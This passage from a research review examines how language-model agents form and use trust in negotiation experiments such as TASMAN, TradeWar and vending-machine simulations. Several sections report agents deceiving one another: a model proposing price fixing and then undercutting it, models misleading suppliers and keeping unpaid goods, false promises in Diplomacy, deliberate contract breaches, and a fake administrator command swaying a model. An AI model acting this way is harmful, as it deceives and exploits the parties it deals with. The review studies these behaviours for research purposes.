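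DipBlue got its best result when one of the other players was a naive version of itself, which made agreements but couldn't notice when somebody broke them. It did less well alongside a full copy of itself. Ferreira and colleagues take this as evidence for trust reasoning. However, DipBlue could betray the naive player without consequences, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of spotting betrayal from the benefit of committing it.

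### TASMAN: five parties and a saboteur

DipBlue's code determines how a score affects its moves. A language model receives the score as text and has to work out what to do with it. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did not always reward a good record. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history yet. (The comparison is not a clean one, because partners without a history appeared only in the first round.)

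In October 2026, Sarker and colleagues published TASMAN, an experiment on whether language models can form useful trust scores and then use them. Five agents negotiate over a project. In one game, a delivery company wants permits for kerbside freight depots in Chicago and must negotiate with the city's transport department, a privacy group, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They must settle five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible packages. Each agent has private scores for the options, which add up to at most 100 for a package, and a private value for ending with no deal.

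In each round, one agent proposes a package and the other four vote simultaneously, giving public reasons. A package passes if at least four of the five agents accept it, including the proposer. The first package to pass ends the game. If none passes in 15 rounds, each agent gets its no-deal value.

One of the five parties secretly wants the talks to fail. It has a plausible set of priorities as a cover, but its no-deal value is above 100, so no package can satisfy it. The four honest parties can outvote this saboteur only if they all vote yes. Every game had between 7 and 10 packages that left all four honest parties better off than no deal.

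The same five parties played 20 games in sequence, with different private scores each time. They carried nothing from one game to the next except a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating it:

- In the *beta* method, the model counts good and bad acts in the transcript, and ordinary code computes the score. Accepting an offer that meets one's stated conditions is a good act. Raising a new objection without explanation once others have met the old one is a bad act. Each game adds at most one unit of evidence.
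- In the *rubric* method, the model calculates five measures and chooses how to weight them. They include how often a party cast one of the two votes that sank a package, and how often its votes contradicted its priorities.
- In the *free-form* method, the model uses whatever criteria it likes.

Some agents saw only their scores and a short definition of trust. Others also received instructions for using the scores, which said that a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best available, and that if one party's vote is already lost, a proposer should satisfy all the others.

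In TASMAN, a package binds every party once it passes, so no party can break a deal. The scores measure good faith in bargaining, and a party that bargains in good faith might still fail to carry out a deal where breaking one is possible. The problem of refused deals also doesn't arise, because agents see how the others vote even when a game ends without agreement.

### Identifying the saboteur

An honest agent counts as identifying the saboteur if it gives that party a lower score than the other three. A random ranking would do this a quarter of the time. By the fifth game, agents identified the saboteur in 82.5% to 100% of assessments in the main setting, which had two stubborn parties (*hard bargainers*) and two pragmatic ones.

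The best method depended on the model. Sarker and colleagues focused on two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning on. On average, Gemini identified the saboteur in about 98% of its free-form assessments but only 74% to 77% of those made with the rubric. Grok did so in 95.5% to 97.4% of its rubric assessments, but its free-form rate was 75.1% without instructions and 89.2% with them. The beta method was never the best for either model, but it was the only one that stayed above 89% throughout.

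The beta scores separated the honest parties, who ended up at 0.75 to 0.80, from the saboteur, at 0.42 to 0.51. The saboteur's score was close to a stranger's because agents reported few bad acts. An agent could have identified the saboteur by comparing the parties' scores, but would have learned little from the saboteur's score alone.

Free-form scores also depended on what each agent understood by trust. When Grok agents had instructions, the hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the pragmatic agents. Their private reasoning suggests this was because hard bargainers often took steady rejection as a sign of reliability, while pragmatic agents took it as unwillingness to cooperate.

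### Agreement rates and controls

Identifying the saboteur did not reliably produce more deals. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement. Each figure comes from 200 games, and most have a margin of error of 5 to 10 points.

| Condition | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
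| Beta, scores only | 53.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Beta, with instructions | 50.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| Rubric, scores only | 48.5 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Rubric, with instructions | 45.0 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
| Free-form, scores only | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Free-form, with instructions | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, with instructions | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
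| Random scores, with instructions | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Trust scores alone never raised the agreement rate significantly. When Grok received both scores and instructions, its agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than without scores.

The instructions contain sensible bargaining advice, which might have helped even without information about the saboteur. The last two rows test this. When every score stayed at 0.5, the same instructions lowered agreement by 5.0 or 5.5 points in three of the four columns and raised it by 3.5 in the other. With random scores, agreement changed by −3 to +10 points, and Sarker and colleagues could not distinguish any of these changes from chance. Agreement was higher with informative scores than with random ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 19 points.

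### The trust-agreement gap

Instructions might also have led agents to form better scores. To separate the two effects, Sarker and colleagues ran a replay with Grok. They took the scores that agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents that had instructions. These are the results with one hard bargainer:

| Method | Scores only | Same scores, with instructions | Gain in points |
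|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 ± 6.8 |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 ± 10.4 |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 ± 12.4 |

The original scores had already identified the saboteur in at least 91% of assessments, so the agents were missing deals they could have made with the same scores. Sarker and colleagues call this loss the *trust-agreement gap*. They define it as the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores, under any instructions about trust, minus its actual rate. Nobody can try every instruction, so each gain in the table is a lower bound on the gap.

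The largest gains partly reflect a low starting point. In this setting, Grok agents with no scores agreed in 45.5% of games, ten points more than agents with beta scores and no instructions. The replay raised agreement 16 to 20.5 points above that 45.5%. Agreement was 6 to 10.5 points higher with the replay than with random scores and the same instructions, and 12.5 to 17 points higher than with fixed scores. With two hard bargainers, the replay added only 3.5 to 8 points over scores alone, and none of those gains was clearly different from zero.

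Adding instructions did not significantly change Gemini's agreement rate, with changes ranging from −3.5 to +4 points. Sarker and colleagues did not run the replay with Gemini, and other instructions might have worked better.

### The vote that mattered

Most failed games came close to success. An honest party proposed a package that would have benefited all four honest parties, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur voted against it. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of the failed games that Gemini played with trust scores, and in up to 48% of Grok's.

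The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that its own vote was decisive. One agent reasoned that the safety board was bound to reject the package, so the deal would fail however the agent itself voted. It had predicted the saboteur's vote correctly but misapplied the rules. A package survives one rejection, so with the board certain to vote no, the agent's own vote was the one that could still make the deal fail.

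The instructions spell out this arithmetic for proposers and warn voters against waiting for a habitual blocker. In response, Grok's hard bargainers accepted 7.4 to 11.5 points more of the honest parties' offers in the replay with two hard bargainers. When they settled, 62% of them argued that the saboteur would keep blocking, up from 35%. Gemini ignored or overrode its trust scores in 74% to 94% of its decisive rejections, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. The prompts encouraged some of this stubbornness by telling hard bargainers to reject a barely acceptable package by default and to settle only on good evidence that the others would offer no more.

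Some proposers also lost votes because agents distrusted them. Agents accepted 46% to 58% of offers above their own no-deal value when they trusted the proposer, and 18.5% to 42% when they didn't. In a binding deal, the proposer's character doesn't change what a package is worth, so rejecting an offer above the no-deal value makes sense only if a better one is likely to follow. Most of the distrusted proposers whose offers were rejected were saboteurs. But when Gemini used the rubric, 70% or more of its low-trust votes were on proposals from honest parties, mostly hard bargainers it had misjudged.

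More accurate scores would not necessarily have helped. Sarker and colleagues varied the starting score for Grok's free-form method. Starting at 0.1 (suspicious) instead of 0.9 (trusting) raised detection by 14 points, but agreement was 51.5% with the lower start and 53.5% with the higher one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, both with reasoning, had less to gain from trust scores because they reached agreement in about 95% of games without them. Sarker and colleagues therefore concentrated on the two weaker negotiators. Neither of these weaker models is close to the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of their gap is a poor guide to how a leading model would use a trust score. The saboteur also had the same aim in all 20 games, so the experiment does not test agents against a party that builds a good score before it starts obstructing.

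## Partners who sign but cannot deliver: the TradeWar simulation

A beta score falls by the same amount whether a supplier cheats or runs out of stock, though the buyer's best response may be quite different in each case. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) describe a simulated economy in which countries sign valid trade deals and then deliver only part of what they promised because they don't have enough to sell.

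### From signature to shipment

Six countries trade with each other for five years. In the first quarter of each year, pairs of countries can bargain in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. Their deals can contain two kinds of term. An importer can change a tariff, or it can grant an exporter a share of its purchases of some product. Once both sides have signed, a program checks that each term

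- involves only those two countries, in the right roles;
- concerns a product that they can trade with each other;
- is of a supported type;
- leaves the importer's shares adding up to no more than 100%.

The program discards terms that fail. None of these checks compares what an exporter has promised with what it can produce.

Granting a share takes business away from other suppliers. Suppose importer A needs 100 units of a product and buys 60 from one supplier and 40 from another. If it grants a new exporter a 50% share, the simulation cuts the old suppliers' sales proportionally, to 30 and 20 units.

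At the end of each quarter, a step called *settlement* works out how much each exporter ships. Importer $i$'s order, $r_i$, is its demand multiplied by the share it granted. If the exporter's capacity $K$ covers all its orders, everybody receives the full amount. Otherwise importer $i$ receives

$$x_i = K\,\frac{\lambda_i r_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j r_j},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a priority weight. In this invented example, the new exporter can produce 60 units and has three buyers:

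| Buyer | Demand | Share granted | Order | Delivered, equal weights | Delivered, A's weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 50% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| C | 80 | 25% | 20 | 12 | 8 |

With equal weights, each buyer gets 60% of its order. A now has 30 units from the new exporter and 50 from its old suppliers. That total of 80 is 20 fewer than it had before it signed. In the notation used earlier, $L$ is below $d$ even though nobody has cheated.

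Because the formula sets the shipments, an exporter never decides at this stage to hold goods back. But it can sign for more orders than it can fill.

### TACTIC's partner profiles

Kong and colleagues also built an agent for this economy, called TACTIC. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, plans and writes the messages, while fixed rules maintain a profile of each partner covering trust, predictability and readiness to concede. The rules consider whether the partner signs, how its demands change during the talks, and what it delivers at settlement. If a partner delivers less than it signed for, its inferred reliability falls, however cooperative its messages were. A friendly message therefore can't repair the trust value, whereas Russia's false thanks swayed Cicero's imitation network.

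Before negotiating, TACTIC writes a plan with a main demand, a limit on its concessions and a fallback. Using the profile, it proposes only packages that the partner would probably accept and could probably deliver. If B in the example were a TACTIC agent, it might ask for less next year or turn to another supplier.

After settlement, the language model also writes a diagnosis. It can report a *superficial agreement trap*, in which friendly talk never became a valid term, or an *execution-binding failure*, in which a valid term achieved too little. The prompt gives a partner that could not deliver as an example of the second. TACTIC's diagnosis can therefore note that a partner was short of goods, but the fixed rules still lower the partner's reliability.

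Kong and colleagues describe a case in which TACTIC ran a manufacturing country that wanted to export more vehicles. The importer refused a large share, and after a year the unmet part of the export target had fallen only from 18% to 17%. In a later game, TACTIC instead proposed a modest deal on machinery, with a 6.5-point increase in share and a small tariff cut. The unmet part of the machinery target fell from 22% to 9%.

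### Agreement rates and economic scores

The main measure is a country's *Economic Health Index* at the end of the game, on a scale from 0 to 100. Growth and trade balance each count for 20 points, and unemployment, inflation, export targets and import targets for 15 each. Kong and colleagues ran 100 games in which one type of agent controlled three countries and another type controlled the other three.

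| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final score | Trade targets completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
| Rule-based | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
| Prompted language model | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| The same, with memory within a game | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to what deals are worth, and the sizes of the gaps between agents support them. The prompted model reached agreement 40 points more often than the rule-based program and scored 10.2 points higher, while TACTIC reached agreement only 10 points more often than the prompted model and scored 11.7 points higher. But both measures rank the five agents in the same order, so one could have identified the best agent here from agreement rates alone. A score of 57.1 does not mean that 57.1% of the goods arrived, since even the random agent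 scored 38.4.

TACTIC can also carry its memory, profiles and strategy notes from one game to the next. Over 20 games against the prompted model, its average score rose from 58.2 in the first three games to 73.2 in the last three. A version that kept nothing between games still gained 6.8 points, rising from 58.4 to 65.2, perhaps because the later games were easier or by chance, as there were only three runs of each sequence. Carrying information forward therefore probably explains about eight of the fifteen points TACTIC gained.

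It is also hard to say how much the partner profiles contributed. Kong and colleagues added TACTIC's parts one at a time:

| Parts included | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6 |
| Memory | 55.3 |
| Memory and partner profiles | 59.0 |
| Memory, profiles and planning | 63.9 |
| All of these and written diagnosis | 68.8 |

The profiles added 3.7 points, but might have added more or less in a different order. The experiment also doesn't separate trust from the other two parts of the profile.

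One stress test halved an energy exporter's output from the first quarter onwards. TACTIC's score fell by 25.3%, compared with 42.3% for the prompted model. The test also halved the exporter's published export cap, so buyers had a public sign of the shortage and didn't have to infer it from missing deliveries.

### When a shortage looks like a betrayal

Suppose B receives 18 of the 30 units it ordered, decides the exporter has cheated, and cancels the deal. B has then lost a supplier of 18 units, which is a mistake unless it can get those units elsewhere.

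A smaller order might have worked, but only if the other buyers ordered less too. If all three cut their orders to 60%, the exporter would fill every one. If only B cut its order, from 30 to 18, the exporter would still owe 88 units and B would get 12.3. B would do better to exaggerate its order to 60, which would get it 27.7 units at the expense of A and C. B's exaggeration would also worsen the exporter's record, because the exporter would fill only 46% of each order.

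*Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2015) traces this problem to most trust models' assumption that a partner can handle any number of requests without its performance suffering. When agents all choose the partner with the best reputation, they overload it, and an honest partner then misses deadlines and loses its reputation. In the example, if A took its order elsewhere, the exporter would owe only 50 units and deliver them all. B and C would see its performance rise from 60% to 100% with no change in its honesty or capacity.

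In *A Reputation Management Approach for Resource Constrained Trustee Agents*, Yu, Miao and colleagues propose that the partner itself decide which requests to accept, so that its reputation doesn't suffer from things it can't control. In simulations, this used the partners' combined capacity almost as well as possible. TradeWar's exporter could do the same by refusing C's order and part of A's, though it would need to know its own capacity and be willing to turn business away.

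### Evidence that would tell them apart

B's own deliveries say little about the cause. If A's priority weight doubles, B's shipment falls from 18 to 12, and B would see the same 12 if the exporter had secretly sold six of its units to somebody else. More evidence would help:

| Evidence | Suggests a shortage | Suggests bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| Output and stock | The exporter shipped all it had | It kept goods back or sold them outside its contracts |
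| Other buyers' deliveries | Everyone with the same priority got a similar fraction | Buyers who offered more got full orders |
| Lower total orders | Deliveries become complete | Deliveries stay short |
| Timing | The shortfall follows an outage or spoilage | It follows a better offer or the last payment |

A buyer would also want to know what the exporter had already promised when it signed. An exporter that accepts orders for 100 units with a capacity of 60 can't deliver them all, but it bears some blame if it knew both figures. A marketplace could catch this by adding up each exporter's orders before approving another. *Empty Commitments* similarly checks chatbots' promises against what they can do. A chatbot may, for example, promise a reminder tomorrow when it can't act until the user writes again. When four small models had no tools and weren't told about these limits, they made promises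 they couldn't keep, or falsely reported an action as done, in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the small models what they couldn't do cut their failures nearly in half.

In Sajja and Zimmermann's catering contracts, only the supplier sees its stock, spoilage and incoming ingredients. But the researchers could read the supplier's private reasoning, and they found sharp differences between models when they analysed first breaches.

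| Supplier | Games with a breach | Deliberate | Planning failure | Misread terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | 65.5% | 6.9% |

The last three columns are shares of the breaches that the analysis could classify. A customer who was short of food would have good reason to suspect Claude and to give Gemini the benefit of the doubt. But a programmed supplier that always tried to comply breached in only 2.8% of games, so better planning would have prevented most of Gemini's failures. "Could not deliver" covers both suppliers that would have failed under any plan and suppliers that planned badly, and only the second group would benefit from advice.

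### Forgiving the right amount

An agent that can't see the cause can still estimate it. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, study a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each intended move flips by accident with probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose an agent believes with probability $b$ that its partner meant to cooperate, and then sees it defect. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the defection was an accident is

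$$\frac{b\,\varepsilon}{b\,\varepsilon+(1-b)(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which exceeds one half only when $b > 1-\varepsilon$. With 10% accidents, an agent that started at 95% should think an accident more likely than not (68%). One that started at 80% should suspect intent, with the chance of an accident at 31%. The same shortfall can therefore justify patience with one partner and suspicion of another.

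Mahadew and Shock compared an agent that reasons this way with one that treats every move as intended. They report that the first agent did consistently better against a partner that copies its opponent's last move, although the two scored almost the same in shorter tuning runs. When both players inferred intentions, cooperation held up at a 5% accident rate but collapsed between 10% and 15%. The agents could still tell accidents from intent very well, but the first few retaliations were deliberate, and each side correctly recognised them as such and retaliated in turn. A buyer that punishes an innocent shortage could likewise make a willing supplier unwilling to deliver.

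The agent in this study also knew the true accident rate, and the accidents were independent of each other. Shortages, however, tend to recur every quarter until somebody changes an order, so an agent that expected independent accidents would soon mistake a string of shortages for bad faith.

Explanations can help restore cooperation. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), language models played a repeated game with random errors. After both sides had defected, one type of agent returned to cooperation with probability 0.22 when agents could send messages and 0.09 when they couldn't. The benefit depended on the messages being honest, but an exporter that has sold a buyer's goods elsewhere will also claim a shortage. TradeWar's exporters can't explain promptly in any case, because talks stop until the following year.

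The parties could also write the contract so that the cause of a shortfall matters less. In the catering experiment, they could agree to reduce the next payment, add the missing food to a later delivery, or accept a substitute of equal value. Sajja and Zimmermann calculated that, at the same level of reliability, the best contracts with such clauses were worth more than the best ones without them. The language models left these clauses out unless told to include them, and even then the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

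### What a synthetic economy can support

TradeWar shows that valid, sincerely meant agreements can fail when exporters have limited capacity. The penalty for those failures depends on the scoring. An importer that received 60% of its target for every critical import would directly lose 6 points out of 100, while it would lose 15 if inflation rose from 2% to 8%. A government short of medicine or fuel might weigh shortages and inflation very differently. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could change the ranking of the agents, and that TACTIC may have had an advantage because they designed it together with its test. They also used the same small language model for every agent that relied on one.

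The simulation is weaker evidence about attribution, because its exporters can't withhold goods they have. Lowering trust after every shortfall can lead TACTIC to avoid an overloaded exporter, which may be sensible, but it never encounters a dishonest one. A better test would mix overloaded exporters with others that divert goods to whoever pays most. It could compare TACTIC with an agent that scores ability and willingness separately, following *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019), which treats them as two kinds of trust. After a shortage, that agent would cut its order but keep the partner.

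## What language models assume about the other side by default

TACTIC profiles its partners using rules its designers wrote, but most language models that negotiate have no such rules. A developer gives the model a goal and access to the conversation, so its assumptions about its partner must come from its training and from what the partner writes. Researchers can test those assumptions by setting up negotiations in which they know the facts about the partner.

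### How well models read a partner's priorities

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 scenarios, each a job offer or a supplier contract with five issues to settle. Each side has a private table of points, worth up to 100 in total, and should refuse any deal worth less than 30. On one issue, both sides want the same outcome. On another, they want opposite outcomes and care equally. Two others matter much more to one side than to the other, so the sides can trade concessions. The last matters little to either.

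Models from two families negotiated every scenario four times, swapping seats. They were either told to be truthful about their priorities or allowed to mislead. They reached agreement in 154 of the 160 negotiations. Only one of those deals was efficient, meaning that neither side could have gained without the other losing. The average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value, and 76.6% of deals missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing.

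A package picked at random from those both sides would accept does about as well on that shared issue and loses 24.1% of the joint value, so negotiating gained the models very little. Models told to be truthful still lost 19.5%, so deception was not the main problem.

People seem to do better than language models at reaching outcomes both sides want. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a review of 32 studies in which negotiators missed such an outcome in about one agreement in five, though the tasks were different. In the paper's own experiment, GPT-4.1 privately interviewed pairs of people who had just made a deal and suggested a better one, which the pairs adopted 87% of the time. A model can apparently combine two people's interests when its job is to ask about them.

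Li and colleagues asked a single model 2,880 questions about fixed transcripts of the negotiations, changing one detail at a time, to find out what the negotiators could have known. When the model read from a negotiator's point of view, it correctly named the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. It was hardly more confident when it was right (0.537 on average) than when it was wrong (0.520), so its confidence was not useful for spotting its errors.

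The model's estimate of its partner's limit was off by an average of 22.9 points. When Li and colleagues described the partner as senior rather than junior, the estimate rose by 1.10 points and the error by 1.09, which suggests that nearly all the estimates were already too high. The true limit was 30, so the typical estimate must have been around 53. A negotiator with that estimate would concede more than it had to, and might dismiss a deal worth 40 to its partner as impossible.

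### Filling the gaps with one's own preferences

Li and colleagues also tested whether a reader's own interests affected its answers. They gave each transcript to a reader outside the negotiation that had its own points table, and changed only that table. The reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when they were opposed. A reader that relied only on the transcript would have given the same answers in both cases.

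Other changes had less effect. Accuracy was 52.5% when the partner's messages had an assertive tone and 47.2% when they had an accommodating one. Calling the partner senior or junior did not change accuracy. When the transcript was ambiguous, the model evidently assumed that its partner's priorities matched its own, and a model that does this will seem accurate as long as they do match.

Li and colleagues then asked the model what the partner believed about the reader's priorities. In the ultimatum game study's terms, this question requires deeper mentalising, yet the model did better on it. Its answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time.

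Li and colleagues conclude that language model agents track the conversation better than they track what the other side wants. Suppose a job candidate talks mostly about salary but cares most about working from home. The employer concludes that salary matters most, and the candidate correctly predicts that the employer thinks so. Both have followed the conversation, but the employer still doesn't know what the candidate wants.

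However, the 72.5% probably overstates how well the model predicts its partner. The same model answered for both sides after reading the same transcript, so it was partly predicting its own reading. A different model might have been harder to predict.

### What this implies about compliance

The audit measures knowledge of preferences, not of compliance. Li and colleagues scored each deal as soon as the parties agreed, so nobody had a chance to break one. The 51.2% therefore doesn't show whether the models trusted their partners too much.

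An agent that predicts compliance from interests, as Cicero does, needs to know its partner's priorities, because the partner's temptation to breach depends on them. Suppose a supplier promises a buyer exclusive rights and fast delivery. Breaking exclusivity would gain the supplier 12 points, and delivering late would gain it 3. A buyer who thinks late delivery is the more tempting breach will write penalties for it and leave exclusivity unprotected.

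Projection might also extend to honesty, so a model that would keep its own promises would expect its partner to do the same. This is only a guess, because Li and colleagues varied what the reader wanted but not its honesty.

Even perfect knowledge of preferences would not determine $p$. In Sajja and Zimmermann's catering contracts, suppliers with the same instructions and payoffs breached at very different rates, depending on which model played the role.

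### Rehearsing against a simulated partner

A model that meets the same partner repeatedly has more information about that partner, but may not use it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents bargain over the same item 20 times. The item cost the seller 43 and was worth 63 to the buyer, leaving 20 to divide. The agents saw the results of earlier rounds, but most did about as well at the end as at the beginning.

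Liu and colleagues therefore had the agent rehearse each move before making it:

1. Another language model reads the record of past negotiations, summarises how the partner behaves and takes on its role.
2. The agent thinks of several strategies, normally five, and writes a message and an offer for each.
3. For each candidate, the agent and the simulated partner play out the rest of the negotiation.
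4. The agent sends the candidate that earned it the most in simulation, then repeats the process on its next turn.

The method adapts *fictitious play*, a game theory idea in which a player assumes its opponent will choose each action as often as it has in the past, and picks the best reply. Exact sentences rarely recur in a negotiation, so a language model has to simulate the partner by imitating its habits instead of counting its moves. This simulator usually ran on the same model as the agent. When the real partner also ran on that model, Liu and colleagues used a smaller one as the simulator so that the agent would not be predicting itself.

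The table shows the average gain over the same model negotiating without any of this, on the study's reward scale. The partner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most margins of error are between 1 and 3 points.

| Version | Claude buys | Claude sells | Qwen buys | Qwen sells | Llama buys | Llama sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.0 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 18.5 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| Without separate strategies | −1.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 11.6 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
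| A judge model instead of simulation | 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 18.1 | −1.8 | 10.6 |
| Simulation within a single answer | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 11.1 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

The full method has the highest average in every column, but part of its advantage comes from more varied offers to choose from. In four of the six columns, dropping the separate strategies lowered the average more than replacing the simulated partner with a judge that picked the most promising offer. For Qwen as a seller, the judge did almost as well as the simulation. With four candidates, a Gemini agent used about eleven times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as it did without the method.

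An agent that plans against a simulated partner can only do well if the simulation is reasonably accurate. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real partner give to any set of replies at turn $h$. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, Liu and colleagues prove that the simulated value of a plan is wrong by at most

$$\sum_h \varepsilon_h,$$

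where the sum covers the partner's remaining turns. They give the same limit for the loss from choosing the plan that looks best, but that loss can be up to twice as large, because the simulator may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one. Suppose that offers A and B are each worth 1 if the partner accepts, that it would accept A with probability 0.60 and B with probability 0.50, and that the simulator predicts 0.54 and 0.55. Neither forecast is off by more than 0.06, yet the agent chooses B and loses 0.10.

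In these games, an accepted deal takes effect immediately. If the partner could break it, the simulator would also have to predict whether the partner would comply. If it treated compliance as certain when the true probability was 0.2, it would be off by 0.8 on that move alone, and the limit would guarantee almost nothing.

### Assuming the best when uncertain

When the simulator doesn't know how the partner would respond, it is instructed to "be optimistic and assume the best outcome" for the agent it is helping. Liu and colleagues took this idea from reinforcement learning, where optimism encourages an agent to try options it knows little about and learn from them even if they disappoint.

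Optimism makes sense when the partner can only accept or refuse. If an offer is overambitious, the agent loses at most one bargain, and recording the refusal improves its next forecast. Optimism also helps an agent avoid getting stuck refusing every deal, which can happen to an agent with a low trust score.

Optimism about the other side's compliance also protects against one kind of dishonesty. If a seller falsely claims that it cannot go below 60, an optimistic simulator will tend to predict that the seller will give in, so the buyer keeps pushing for a lower price. This might partly correct the tendency Li and colleagues found to overestimate a partner's limit.

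But an agent that assumes its partner will keep a promise repeats the Baseline Negotiator's mistake. If an optimistic simulator leads the agent to sign deal X from the start with a partner that complies one time in five, the agent loses an average of 4.

The agent's loss depends on how often it meets new partners. If it deals with one such partner and stops after the first breach, it signs 1.25 deals on average and loses 5 in total compared with staying out. If it meets 20 such partners in turn, it faces the same uncertainty each time and loses 80. A patient cheat can do more damage by keeping small promises until the simulator's summary describes a reliable partner. The simulator's prediction is then no longer uncertain, so removing the optimistic instruction would not help.

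Liu and colleagues tested versions without the separate strategies and without the simulated partner, but none without the instruction to be optimistic, so it is unclear how much that instruction contributed to the gains. A designer could keep the instruction for predicting what a partner will accept, and have the simulator use the partner's record and its gain from a breach to estimate compliance separately.

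### Models that believed a false promise

In July 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had three models run competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. The models could email each other under human names. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, according to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026). The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 kept to the agreement, and its water sales fell to zero overnight, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026).

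Opus could have seen this coming. At $2.15, a bottle earned 65 cents, so if the three machines shared customers equally, each would make about 22 cents per customer. A machine that charged a cent less and took every customer would make 64 cents, almost three times as much. Opus knew its own costs and the proposed price, which was enough for this sum. (The agreement was price fixing, so customers were better off when Sol broke it.)

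Opus accused Sol of manipulation the next day and matched its price. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus for undercutting the agreed price, but management never intervened. Despite the early loss, Opus finished the year with about $7,000, compared with $7,400 for Sol and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed.

GPT-5.1, an older model in Andon Labs' single-player test, trusted its suppliers too much. Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, describes a case in which the model paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. Here, as in TradeWar, the partner may have been unable rather than unwilling to deliver.

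Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded on prices, but all of them deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed on, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four competitive games.

In a 2025 series of *Diplomacy* matches between language models, a Claude model lost a game after accepting a false promise. OpenAI's o3 persuaded it to abandon its ally, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by offering the prospect of a four-way draw. According to Firstpost, o3 then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won. The rules on the organiser's page, Every's *AI Diplomacy*, give victory to the first player with 18 supply centres and mention no draw, so Claude may have accepted a promise that o3 could not have kept.

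These are single episodes, which reporters probably chose because they were striking. Duffy and colleagues provide some base rates from the same game. They tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games:

| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10% to 30% |
| Not to attack, or to help defend | 19% to 49% |
| To join an attack | 60% to 78% |
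| To support another player's unit | 66% to 76% |

Players failed to keep about seven in ten of their offers of support. Some of these breaches may have been mistakes, because the models often wrote invalid orders, especially for support. GPT-4o identified the promises and judged whether players had kept them, and repeated checks of its judgements agreed only moderately well.

Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily a model's attitude changes. They set up a position in which six copies of Mistral-Small regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lies made a recipient less hostile 11% of the time, and appeals to reason, empathy or fairness worked less often. A command that falsely claimed to come from an administrator worked 31% of the time. The experiment covers one small model and a single round of talks, so it doesn't show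 how much the recipients would have lost by becoming less hostile.

### Refusing and punishing too much

Some models err in the other direction. In a tournament of repeated games reported by 404 Media, researchers described OpenAI's models as "catastrophically cooperative" and Google's Gemini as "strict and punitive", while Claude was the most forgiving after a betrayal. A researcher writing for King's College London similarly describes GPT in a game theory experiment as hoping for the best, Claude as savvy and flexible, and Gemini as ruthless. In the same researcher's later simulation of nuclear crises, three models again took very different approaches. Models from different companies therefore seem to start with different assumptions, even when nobody has given them a model of the other side.

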